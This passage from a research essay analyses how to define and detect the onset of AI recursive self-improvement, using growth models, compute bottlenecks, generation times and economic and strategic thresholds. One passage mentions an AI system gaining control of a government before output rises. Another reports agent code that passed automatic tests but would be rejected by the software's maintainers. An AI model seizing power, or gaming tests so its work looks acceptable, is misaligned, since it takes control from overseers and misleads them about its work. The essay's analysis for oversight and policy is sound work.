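The product can also rise above 1 temporarily when AI is good at improving only some parts of model training, because the other parts eventually limit overall improvement, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI's uneven abilities make spurts likely. A single measurement above 1 is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

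### What the estimates say

Researchers estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort put into it grew. Epoch AI did this for several fields, and Eth and Davidson collected its results and added some rougher estimates of their own.

| Field | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
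| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very rough | Eth and Davidson |
| AI algorithms, counting chips as well as staff as effort | About 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |

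Eth and Davidson's best guess of r for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. They adjusted the measured values upward, partly because methods applied after training and improvements in models' capabilities, rather than their cost, might each double r. These adjustments are plausible, but they are guesses. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and find ranges that lie on both sides of 1. They warn that the measures of both effort and results are very imperfect.

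Some of the progress credited to researchers in the vision estimate probably came from chips. Epoch AI measured effort by counting the people who published papers on computer vision and deep learning, but over the same years those people got far more computing power for their experiments. The part of the progress that came from chips would disappear if the supply of chips were fixed. This may be why Cunningham and colleagues, who count chips as effort, get a lower figure. They take both software efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year, which puts r at 1, the tipping point.

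They also try to work out whether the whole loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into a single scale. From past models, they estimate that their third elasticity is about 6.5. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. A company could test this by giving the old model and the new one to similar teams.

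No such result is public, so the economists use a comparison over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% a point, and reaching 15% would have taken roughly a tenfold gain overall. The economists think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and that the resulting speedup in research would be smaller still. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

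The second half of that conclusion is safer than the first. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI software has become ten times as efficient each year, counting every kind of improvement. If that is right and effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to 7% a point, less than the 9%. An average over 16 points would also hide any recent rise. In a note for METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, two members of the team call the paper's calibration a first draft and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

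### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

The main objection to the idea that a software loop could sustain itself is that research requires experiments, which require chips. If a company has a million AI researchers but a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers may be waiting to run experiments.

Whether this happens depends on how well thinking can replace computing. More careful researchers might design one good experiment where others would run ten. Or ideas about large models may have to be tested on large models, however clever the researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The more easily researchers and computing can replace each other,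 the more these companies should have shifted their spending towards computing.

Whitfill and Wu tried two models. The first treats all research computing alike and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that labour can largely stand in for compute, so a software explosion still depends on r being above 1. The second model assumes that research progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the result can't be distinguished from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so AI labour couldn't set off an explosion unless ideas got easier to find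 as research advanced. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions, depending on an assumption about what an experiment is. The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Getting the ratio wrong would do little harm if the true ratio were constant. But a later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at 10%. The categories may not match exactly, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on a constant third. As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, the assumption is worst for their second model, because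 a constant ratio fixes the number of large experiments throughout.

Eth and Davidson have several replies to the objection. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could find bugs before a run begins, stop it once the answer is clear and favour methods that need little compute, such as better instructions or tools for an existing model. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

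The last reply is the strongest because it addresses the assumption on which the two models differ, but it is unclear how far it applies. OpenAI was predicting how a known design would behave at a larger size. It may be harder to find out whether a new design is better at that size, and other research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that many past improvements helped large models more than small ones. This may be because companies expected to have more chips each year and looked for methods that would use them. With a fixed number of chips, they might have found different methods. On this evidence, a chip shortage would probably slow the loop, but nobody knows whether it would push the loop below the tipping point.

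An experiment could tell us more than further analysis of past spending. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing their research teams get. AI labour would make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, with twice the chips, and with both.

### Loops that run through chips

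In reality the number of chips isn't fixed, and AI can help to increase it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three loops:

- *Software:* AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods for the chips that already exist.
- *Chip technology:* AI designs better chips, or better ways of making them, and these run more capable AI.
- *Chip production:* AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

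The software loop could be the quickest, since a new algorithm can spread through a data centre in a day. A new chip design has to go through a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. But hardware research seems to have had higher returns. Eth and Davidson put r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, though they think both figures may be too high. Much of the money in chip research also goes to equipment and trials, which extra AI researchers can't replace.

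People sometimes argue that the chip loop has been running for decades, because engineers use computers to design computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested a test of how strong that loop was. He asked how much later Intel's next generation of chips would arrive if its engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from ten years in the future. He didn't claim to know the answers. The same test works for AI research, and the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is a small version of it.

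Revenue can also create a feedback loop, in which better AI brings in money to buy chips, which are then used to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening inside AI companies. When they add this loop to their model, the strengths of the different loops add up, so loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would reach 1.1 and together sustain improvement, although none could do so alone. They leave the revenue loop out of their calibration, partly because the larger economic loops are slower.

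Anyone setting a threshold for self-sustaining improvement has to specify which inputs stay fixed. If the threshold counts gains from reinvested revenue, a company could cross it largely through good sales. Holding the number of chips constant gives a cleaner test of AI improving AI, but that test could show self-improvement dying out while the industry as a whole was accelerating. The fixed-chip version is the better definition of recursive self-improvement, as long as somebody also tracks overall progress, including gains from more chips.

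### Large speed-ups below the self-sustaining point

A speed-up threshold places the onset of recursive self-improvement at some multiple of an earlier rate of AI progress, such as twice that rate. A process can meet either this threshold or the self-sustaining condition without meeting the other, so the threshold is not a reliable substitute for the condition.

If r is again 0.8, but AI takes over the research with a workforce so large that the first doubling takes 1 month instead of 12, software efficiency doubles almost seven times in the first year, about three times in the second and twice in the third. That is nearly 12 doublings in three years, even though each takes longer than the last. The self-sustaining process described earlier, with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, achieves between three and four doublings in the same period. It would take nearly eight years from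 the start to catch up.

Eth and Davidson give a more extreme example. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, AI would make about five years' worth of progress at today's rate in a single year, even with no new chips, and about a year and a half's worth the year after. They call this outcome a fizzle, which is mathematically accurate but understates how fast progress would be in the first year.

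Weak feedback can also speed up AI progress substantially if it has long enough to work. Burtsev simulates a world in which, if AI never helped with its own development, it would take 96 years to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. With feedback that stays below the critical point (R = 1) throughout, it takes 74 years, which is 22 years less. These figures come from invented settings and are not a forecast.

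Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Detecting one requires measuring, over several development cycles, whether each gain in research ability is producing more of the next gain. That takes time, and in the example where r is 0.8, more than half of the doublings in the first three years came in the first year. A government worried about reacting too late would therefore need a speed-up threshold, even if it counted only self-sustaining growth as the real start of recursive self-improvement.

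## Deciding how long the improvement must last

A burst of faster progress that lasted a week would hardly count as the start of recursive self-improvement, but a threshold that took ten years to confirm would be useless. Whoever sets the threshold has to pick a length of time between these, and also has to say what must last:

- *The gain.* The next generation of AI keeps an improvement and builds on it. A better training recipe qualifies, but a correction to a single answer doesn't.
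- *The faster rate.* Progress speeds up and stays at the new pace.
- *The acceleration.* Progress keeps getting faster.

### Why one gain doesn't change the growth rate

Suppose a lab's software efficiency doubles every year, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. In the first year its AI also finds a trick that makes the software 50% more efficient, and every later model uses it. The figures become 100, 300, 600 and 1,200. The lab stays 50% ahead of where it would have been, a lead of about seven months, but its efficiency still doubles once a year. Economists call this a level effect, whereas a growth effect would change the doubling time. By the same arithmetic, the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training time was a lead of about five days.

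The effect of a gain in research productivity on growth also fades as ideas get harder to find, even though the gain helps with everything the lab does afterwards. Suppose r is 1, so that each doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of cumulative research effort. The lab has done 100 units of research so far and plans to do another 100 this year, 200 next year and 400 the year after, which would double efficiency every year. Then AI makes all the lab's researchers permanently twice as productive, but never improves again.

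| End of year | Efficiency without AI | Efficiency with AI | Growth that year with AI | Boost to research needed to quadruple efficiency every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 300 | ×3 | ×3 |
| 2 | 400 | 700 | ×2.3 | ×6 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,500 | ×2.1 | ×12 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,100 | ×2.07 | ×24 |

Efficiency triples in the first year but only slightly more than doubles in the fourth. The researchers are still twice as productive as before, but they used up the easy ideas sooner and now face harder ones. The lab ends up about a year ahead of its old path and stays there. Efficiency would have to quadruple every year to keep progress at twice its old rate. The last column shows how much AI would have to multiply the lab's research effort to achieve that.

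The chip industry has needed more and more research effort to sustain a constant rate of growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites an economic study of Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and companies kept the doublings coming only by devoting vastly more labour and money to them. A threshold that requires a faster rate to last for many years therefore requires repeated gains in research ability, even though it is defined only by speed.

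### From a fizzle to a vertical line

How fast could progress become if the gains kept coming? Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, sorts the possibilities by how the rate of improvement depends on the capability already reached. If A is some measure of AI capability, then

dA/dt = f(A)

and the shape of the function f decides what kind of growth follows.

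| Rate of improvement, f(A) | Capability over time | Time each doubling takes | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero at some level | Levels off (a fizzle) | Longer, until doublings stop | No |
| Constant | Straight line | Twice as long as the last | No |
| √A | Grows with the square of time | 1.4 times as long as the last | No |
| A | Exponential | The same | No |
| A log A | Double exponential | Shorter, but the total has no limit | No |
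| A² | Hyperbola | Half as long as the last | Yes |

A vertical asymptote is a date at which the model's capability reaches infinity. There is one if the total time for all the doublings is finite. When f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings take one unit in total. When f(A) is A log A and A starts at 2, the doublings take about 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units. They also keep getting shorter, but so slowly that the total grows without limit and the curve never becomes vertical.

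Many economic models leave out this intermediate class because they allow only powers of A. With powers, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, which is why efficiency became infinite after a finite number of months when r was above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses "intelligence singularity" only for infinite intelligence in finite time, and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond human level.

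### Why generation time matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the length of one such cycle. Microphone feedback also grows in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second if the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart.

If the generation time is fixed, growth can't become vertical. Only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Squaring capability every round would take it from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, which is absurdly fast but still finite on every date. Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote only when two conditions both hold:

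1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. The gains add up without limit.

The generation times must shrink fast enough, and the total gain must have no ceiling. Doing better on one condition can't make up for failing the other. The gains can get smaller each round, as long as their total still has no ceiling.

It is hard to tell from the early generations whether generation times are shrinking fast enough to keep their total finite. Suppose two labs each take 12 months for their first generation. The first lab cuts each generation by 10%, to 10.8 months, then 9.7 and so on, so its total never exceeds 120 months, however many generations there are. The second lab takes 12 months divided by the number of the generation, which gives 12, then 6, 4 and 3, and its total grows without limit. Only the first lab is heading for an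 asymptote, but the second looks more likely to be early on, because its tenth generation takes 1.2 months and the first lab's takes 4.6. The first lab's generations don't become shorter than the second's until the 35th.

Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Even a rising growth rate isn't enough, because a measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue in that pattern forever without its curve becoming vertical. This is a strong reason against any threshold that requires the acceleration to continue indefinitely, since no amount of data could show that it will.

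### What keeps generation time up

Training takes up part of each generation. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, reports that training a leading model took about three months in early 2025 and that one to two years passed between major models. Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models had lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. But companies chose longer runs to get better models, and they could choose shorter ones.

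Companies would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If new methods halve the computation that a model needs, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's middle estimate is that once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to halve its training time. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly. The delay is larger if automation arrives suddenly while training still takes 100 days. In one version of Forethought's spreadsheet model, retraining stretches the explosion from about 5 months to 16. The model assumes that retraining happens continuously, so progress in it still goes to infinity, which is the step that Ord disputes.

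Another Forethought estimate supports Ord here. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that between 6 and 16 factors of ten of improvement remain after AI takes over the research. If efficiency must double six times for each halving of the generation time, the low end of that range, a millionfold gain, makes generations only ten times shorter, and the high end makes them about 460 times shorter. A one-year generation would shrink to about five weeks or about 19 hours, but not to zero.

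Experiments and chips could stop the fall much earlier. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment to design the next, so extra researchers can't run them all at once. Chips cause delays when a new generation needs more of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. A company whose supply grew at that rate would wait 18 months for a model that needed four times as many chips. Ord expects the loops to range from decades for a new way of printing chips, through months for a better way of training, to seconds for a change to a harness.

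### How much depends on Ord's assumptions

The very short loops are the main challenge to Ord's conclusion. An AI can rewrite its own instructions or tools without waiting for a training run, and if such changes were enough to keep it improving, the minimum training time wouldn't matter. Ord thinks the gains from these changes would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. That seems likely, given that language models revising their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, but it is a judgement about AI and doesn't follow from the theorem.

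Ord gets the same result whether progress comes in discrete steps or follows smooth equations in which the current rate of improvement depends on capability at some earlier time. The result is also the same whether we measure capability or its logarithm, because if one grows without limit, so does the other. But a narrow measure can mislead. If an AI becomes 100% reliable on a set of tasks, the average time it works on them before making a mistake goes to infinity, even though it may still be poor at everything else.

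For someone setting a threshold, the theorem's biggest limitation is that it concerns infinity, while the danger may come much earlier. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year even if the curve kept its old shape. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

Ord also sketches how an explosion could plausibly unfold. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once that time can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. Under a rule that requires continuing acceleration, recursive self-improvement would count as over just as progress reached its highest growth rate. A better rule would require acceleration at the start and only sustained fast progress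 after that.

### Whether each gain brings another as large

The best-known argument that the gains would continue comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who made Good's argument more exact in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that if the first machine more intelligent than any human surpasses its creators by δ, each later machine can build a successor that surpasses it by at least δ, and enough such steps lead to superintelligence. The argument assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

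Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion rests on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence by about a hundred. But returns may shrink, and Chalmers considers a series in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on. The systems would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same objection and adds that most AI systems so far have shown diminishing returns.

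Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He argues that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet this difference led to the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were still available, so it can't show that high returns will last. It also isn't clear that Turing's lead in design ability was small, or that the machines he designed could design anything themselves.

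Thorstad is right about the example. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers admits that the outcome may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and regrets that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. He also repeats a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, so there should be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, partly because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. So the form of Chalmers's argument can't establish its conclusion without evidence about AI design.

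Showing that recursive self-improvement has started requires much less than Chalmers was trying to prove. Thorstad's objection concerns growth that continues until AI is many times more intelligent than people, but for a start, the thesis might need to hold for only three generations. A company could check this by measuring how much each new model raises the productivity of its research.

The thesis also doesn't determine how fast the improvement happens. At three months a generation, those 49 generations would take more than 12 years. Chalmers gets a much faster result by adding a "speed explosion", in which each machine is also twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. The curve becomes vertical because the generation time keeps halving, as Ord's theorem requires, and it would do so with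 a gain of 1% a generation as well as with 10%.

### Counting generations, months or doublings

A practical rule needs a point at which the improvement has lasted long enough. Three simple rules would require it to last for three generations, 12 months, or three doublings of software efficiency. The table compares these rules in two of the loops described earlier. In the slow loop, r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. In the fast loop, the first doubling takes one month, but r is 0.8, so the improvement eventually fades. For the generations rule, we assume that a generation takes a year in the slow loop and a month in the fast one.

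| Rule | Typical false alarm | Wait in the slow loop | Wait in the fast loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three generations, each helping to make the next better at AI research | Minor releases counted as generations | 3 years | 3 months |
| 12 months of faster progress | A one-off gain, or a large purchase of chips | At least 12 months | 12 months, by which time efficiency has risen more than a hundredfold |
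| Three doublings of software efficiency | One big discovery, or ordinary human research | 32 months | Under 4 months |

The period is easiest to measure in months, and OpenAI's safety policy uses "several months". But if the period is short enough to be useful, one-off gains also count as a start. In the lab whose researchers became twice as productive, efficiency doubled 1.6 times in the first year instead of once. A rule requiring 1.5 times the old rate would count this as a start after 12 months but not after 24, when the average would have dropped to 1.4 times the old rate. Yet waiting even 12 months could be disastrous in a fast loop. Forethought estimates about a 20% chance that ten or more years of progress would happen in a year or less.

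Counting doublings avoids this, because a faster process reaches the third one sooner. The rule also needs a minimum speed, or human research alone would eventually satisfy it. At the estimated rate of a tripling each year, three doublings take about 23 months without any help from AI. The rule needs a fixed unit too. Ord notes that progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent, so "doubling" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. One drawback is that the rule can't be met until efficiency has risen eightfold, however quickly that happens.

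Counting generations comes closest to testing for recursion, because the improvement has to carry over from each model to the next. The wait also gets shorter as the loop speeds up. But companies decide what to call a new model, so three minor updates in a season could pass as three generations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that more frequent releases can make progress look faster in some analyses when nothing else has changed. To avoid this problem, a model should count as a new generation only if switching to it measurably raises research productivity with the same staff and chips.

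With that remedy, three generations is the best of these rules. Three years is still a long time to wait in a slow loop, so a company could issue a warning after the first generation that measurably helped to build a better successor. If the next two generations did the same, the company could backdate the start to the first. If leading AI companies had to report their generation times, as Ord suggests, outsiders could judge how long confirmation was likely to take.

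### If it fizzles, did it start?

Suppose AI meets the three-generation rule, research runs at several times its old pace for two years, and then the gains shrink and progress falls back to its earlier rate.

If the gains soon fizzle out, one answer is that recursive self-improvement started and then stopped. Fermi shut down his reactor after 28 minutes, but the chain reaction had still begun. Ord uses the term for any such loop, including those whose gains quickly fizzle out. Excluding those loops could also mean saying that recursive self-improvement hasn't started when AI is already designing its own successors without people. Forethought gives a 40% chance that software progress wouldn't accelerate even after AI had taken over the research.

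The other answer is that a burst of improvement that dies out doesn't count as a start, because it was never the beginning of an intelligence explosion. Plenty of growth looks explosive for a while. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which world population, whose growth was then accelerating, would become infinite by 2026. The acceleration was real, but population is now expected to level off at around 11 billion. If every burst counted as a start, several might be announced before one that mattered, and people would learn to ignore the announcements.

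The two answers concern different events. In this example, recursive self-improvement started, but an intelligence explosion didn't follow. A threshold that triggers precautions has to depend on what people can know at the time, so later events can't change whether somebody has crossed it. But the risk of false starts is a good reason to also write down when a start is over. One possible rule is that a start is over when two generations in a row have added nothing to research productivity. A company could then relax its precautions, and record a second start if one came.

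## Deciding which domains the improvement must reach

An AI system can improve for many generations without human involvement and still get better only at a board game. An onset threshold therefore has to specify where the improvement must appear. A loose threshold might count gains at games or on benchmarks. A stricter one would require gains in AI research, in the wider economy, or in abilities that shift power between countries.

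### What AlphaZero did not start

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, is the clearest case of self-improvement that never spread. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that uses those suggestions to look ahead. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of the game and started it from random play. It then repeated a cycle:

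1. The program plays against itself. On each move, the search usually finds something better than the network's first suggestion.
2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game.
3. The better network guides the search in the next games, which are then better games to learn from.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. A separate copy took under two hours to overtake the champion program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Another took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

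This would count as the start of recursive self-improvement under several of the earlier tests. Nobody supplied moves or corrections once training began, and each better player helped produce the next. But the learning rule, the network design and the supply of about 5,000 chips stayed the same throughout, and skill at chess doesn't help improve any of them.

The training method was much more general than the players it produced. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could handle three very different games. But a copy that had mastered chess couldn't play shogi, so DeepMind trained another from scratch. A test of which domains the improvement reaches should measure what the improved system itself can do, because people applying a good method to a new problem is ordinary research.

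AlphaZero didn't visibly change the pace of progress in computer chess. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks Stockfish on fixed hardware from 2013 to 2026 and finds gains of around 50 Elo points a year, with no sign of acceleration.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that learned only Go. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that it had ignored centuries of human knowledge about the game and become superhuman in three days. He took this as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI would need much accumulated knowledge and many specialized components for each field, though he granted that the program wasn't a general AI. Hanson replied that one more powerful tool was little evidence about the question that mattered, which was how fast one system could gain on the rest of the world over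 a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy.

Both were partly right. The program showed that very fast gains are possible, which many people had doubted. But a game provides unlimited practice and a definite result, and most work provides neither.

### Using the economy as the test

If the improvement must be broad, the obvious place to look is the economy, which covers nearly everything people will pay for. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world output alone to judge the speed of "takeoff", the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. According to the research group AI Impacts, Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

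Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than ordinary growth. A one-year doubling without a four-year doubling first would be even more unusual. AI Impacts looked for times when output had doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another in the six thousand years before that.

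Christiano meant this as a way to tell slow takeoffs from fast ones. One could adapt it into an onset threshold by saying that recursive self-improvement has started once world output has doubled in four years, but nobody could confirm that before the four years were over.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, looked at what AI could do instead of what the economy had already done. He measured the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritized it. There must also be enough computing power for copies of the AI to replace everyone now doing those tasks. Fixing the weights at 2020 values matters because a task's share of spending tends to shrink once machines do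 it cheaply.

Davidson measures the time from when AI can readily automate 20% of tasks to when it can automate 100%. He calls the starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Workers are paid about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion yearly output, so automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. In 2023 he thought AI could readily automate less than 1%.

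His central guess was that AI would take three years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in the general economy, but five years in research on AI software and hardware. The second period is longer because AI would probably reach 20% of research tasks sooner. If AI finishes automating research no later than everything else, it would reach 20% in research at least about two years before it reached 20% in the economy.

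### Why output would rise late

Growth statistics can miss a large change in AI for years. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects to Christiano's test on these grounds, saying that AI might have no major effect on the economy until it was about to transform it. A reply to that post defends the test with a simple model, in which AI output triples every year and adds to what people produce. If people always produce 100 units, the years around the first one-year doubling look like this:

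| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101 | 1% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before year 5, and a little growth in what people produce would complete the doubling, so this takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people did, and total output would have risen by less than 13% over the previous four years.

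The reply successfully defends Christiano's distinction, but the same numbers are a reason not to use output as an alarm. AI output rises ninefold between years 1 and 3, while total growth never exceeds 7%. Someone waiting for 19% annual growth would notice nothing until year 4.

The model also assumes that AI can replace people everywhere. Suppose instead that households spend half their money on things that AI makes cheaper and half on things it doesn't affect, such as land. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost 55% of what they did. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, they still cost about 50%. A huge difference in what AI can do would barely affect output measured this way. Laws could also limit growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* mentions the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing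 and medicine, however good it becomes.

*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, treats the lag as a safety problem. Kokotajlo thinks the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could come before growth rises. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, along with new factories and products, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to gain control of a government.

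Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output didn't accelerate strongly until around 1850. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison, and he accepts that growth might come first. His more modest conclusion, that the two dates could be years apart in either order, is hard to dispute.

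The delay is especially a problem in a fast loop, like the earlier example that begins with a burst of doublings and then slows down. If companies needed three years to reorganize around new AI, most of the improvement would happen before it showed up in output.

### Tests of power

A strategic test looks for abilities that could change who holds power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead, technological and otherwise, large enough to let whoever has it dominate the world. This threshold is far too late for detecting onset, because if one company or AI could already dominate the world, nobody else would be able to respond.

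Lower strategic thresholds are more useful. Two examples are whether AI can break into a well-defended network without help and whether it makes weapons research much faster. Cyber offence is easier to test, since an evaluator can build a simulated network and see whether the AI gets in, whereas a weapon may need factories and physical trials, and governments have good reasons to keep the results secret.

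These tests show change sooner than economic ones because a single success can matter. But like any capability threshold, they don't test for recursion, since a company could train a very good hacking system using only more chips and human ideas.

### Whether AI research is the only domain that matters

The alternative is to watch only AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives the usual reason, which is that in some economic models, automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. An AI that can design better AI can presumably design one that is better at medicine, hacking or law without first being taught those subjects. This follows Good's argument, which needed only the ability to design machines.

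This is convincing as a claim about what would be enough to start the process, but it doesn't show that improvement in the other domains must come later. AI companies train models on security and mathematics directly, so dangerous abilities could arrive while people still do much of the AI research. A better model also wouldn't bring immediate progress in every other domain, since medicine, for example, would still depend on running drug trials.

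The claim also treats AI research as a single skill. Some parts resemble chess because a computer can score every attempt, such as making a program run faster or reaching a given training loss with less computation. Other parts are harder to grade, such as deciding which research question should get a month of computing time on a company's chips. Progress on the easily scored parts will start a lasting loop of self-improvement only if it carries over to the parts that are harder to grade, or if those parts matter less than researchers think.

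So far, improvement on automatically tested tasks has only partly carried over to practical work. METR's *Notes* describes a check on code that AI agents wrote to fix faults in real software. All of it had passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half. They may have cared about things the tests didn't cover, such as whether the next programmer could understand the code. At that rate, an agent whose code passed the tests 80% of the time would produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time. Capabilities indexes can overstate usefulness for the same reason, because they are built mostly from well-specified tasks.

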